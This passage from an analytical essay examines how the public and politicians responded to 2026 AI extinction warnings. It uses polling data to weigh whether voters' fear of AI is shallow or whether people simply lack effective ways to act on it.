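Politicians had begun to act before the warnings. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they formally unveiled on 23 September. Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place. By 15 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body for AI, according to The Express Tribune.

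It is harder to tell what ordinary people did. Nobody appears to have published counts of calls to lawmakers about AI before and after 8 September, and there is little evidence yet on how many voters chose a candidate in the November midterms because of AI.

The best available evidence on salience is from before the warnings. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument. While 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% both thought extinction likely and did not name it. So about 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and also named AI. That is

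2 / 27 ≈ 7%

of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, the remaining 4% who named AI make up about 5%. Because of rounding, the true figures could differ by a few points, but people who expected AI to end humanity were scarcely more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue. "Don't care" is still too strong, since a voter can care about AI and care more about rent and health insurance.

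SmarterArticles also cites a March Gallup survey of worry about 16 national problems as evidence on salience. Health care came first, and AI was not on the list. The essay infers that Gallup had found no reason to include AI, but respondents could not report worry about a problem the survey didn't ask about. Chapman included AI in its list that spring, and it came third.

The essay reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The turnout shows how small the movement was, but not how people responded to the warnings, which came six months later.

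Meanwhile, people kept using AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it.

### Two readings of the gap

One reading of the polls is that the fear is shallow. On this reading, people who have seen the headlines tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but neither they nor the pollsters expect the answer to change anything. SmarterArticles argues that real convictions lead to visible action, such as campaign groups with paid staff, lawsuits, lobbying and party platforms. The essay compares AI with smoking in public places, same-sex marriage and plastic in the oceans, and concludes that after the September warnings "nothing happened".

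The Argument's survey supports this reading, because believing that humanity will probably die out ought to affect a person's priorities. The comparison with other movements is weaker. Those campaigns took years or decades, whereas the essay appeared less than five weeks after Coxon resigned. AI also already has campaign groups with paid staff, including several whose message tests are described in earlier sections.

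The other reading is that people are afraid but see nothing useful to do. Someone who gave up a chatbot would lose a convenience and make almost no difference to whether a company builds a superintelligence. People's actions can reveal little about their beliefs. Hubinger, for example, thinks AI may well kill everyone, and he still works at Anthropic. Few people would conclude that he doesn't mean it, since he may believe he can do more good by staying.

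Voting offers people little more chance to act on their worries about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. If both candidates promise safety rules, or neither mentions them, even a frightened voter has to choose on other grounds. Most people want government to set standards, as 86% told Quinnipiac, and they may reasonably see that as a job for officials. People have turned up to oppose projects such as data centres, where the decision is local and a crowd can affect it, though mostly for reasons other than fear of extinction.

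The two readings predict different behaviour if people had something effective to do. Researchers could find a state AI safety bill that depends on a few undecided legislators, and tell a random half of those legislators' constituents that a phone call could matter. If the fear is real and people lack only an effective way to act on it, the calls should come mainly from those who had earlier said they were very concerned about extinction. If the fear is shallow, those people should be no more likely to call than their neighbours. The petition in the RFBerlin experiment came closest to such a test. Far fewer people signed than had said they would, which favours the first reading, but nobody had given them a reason to think that signing would work.
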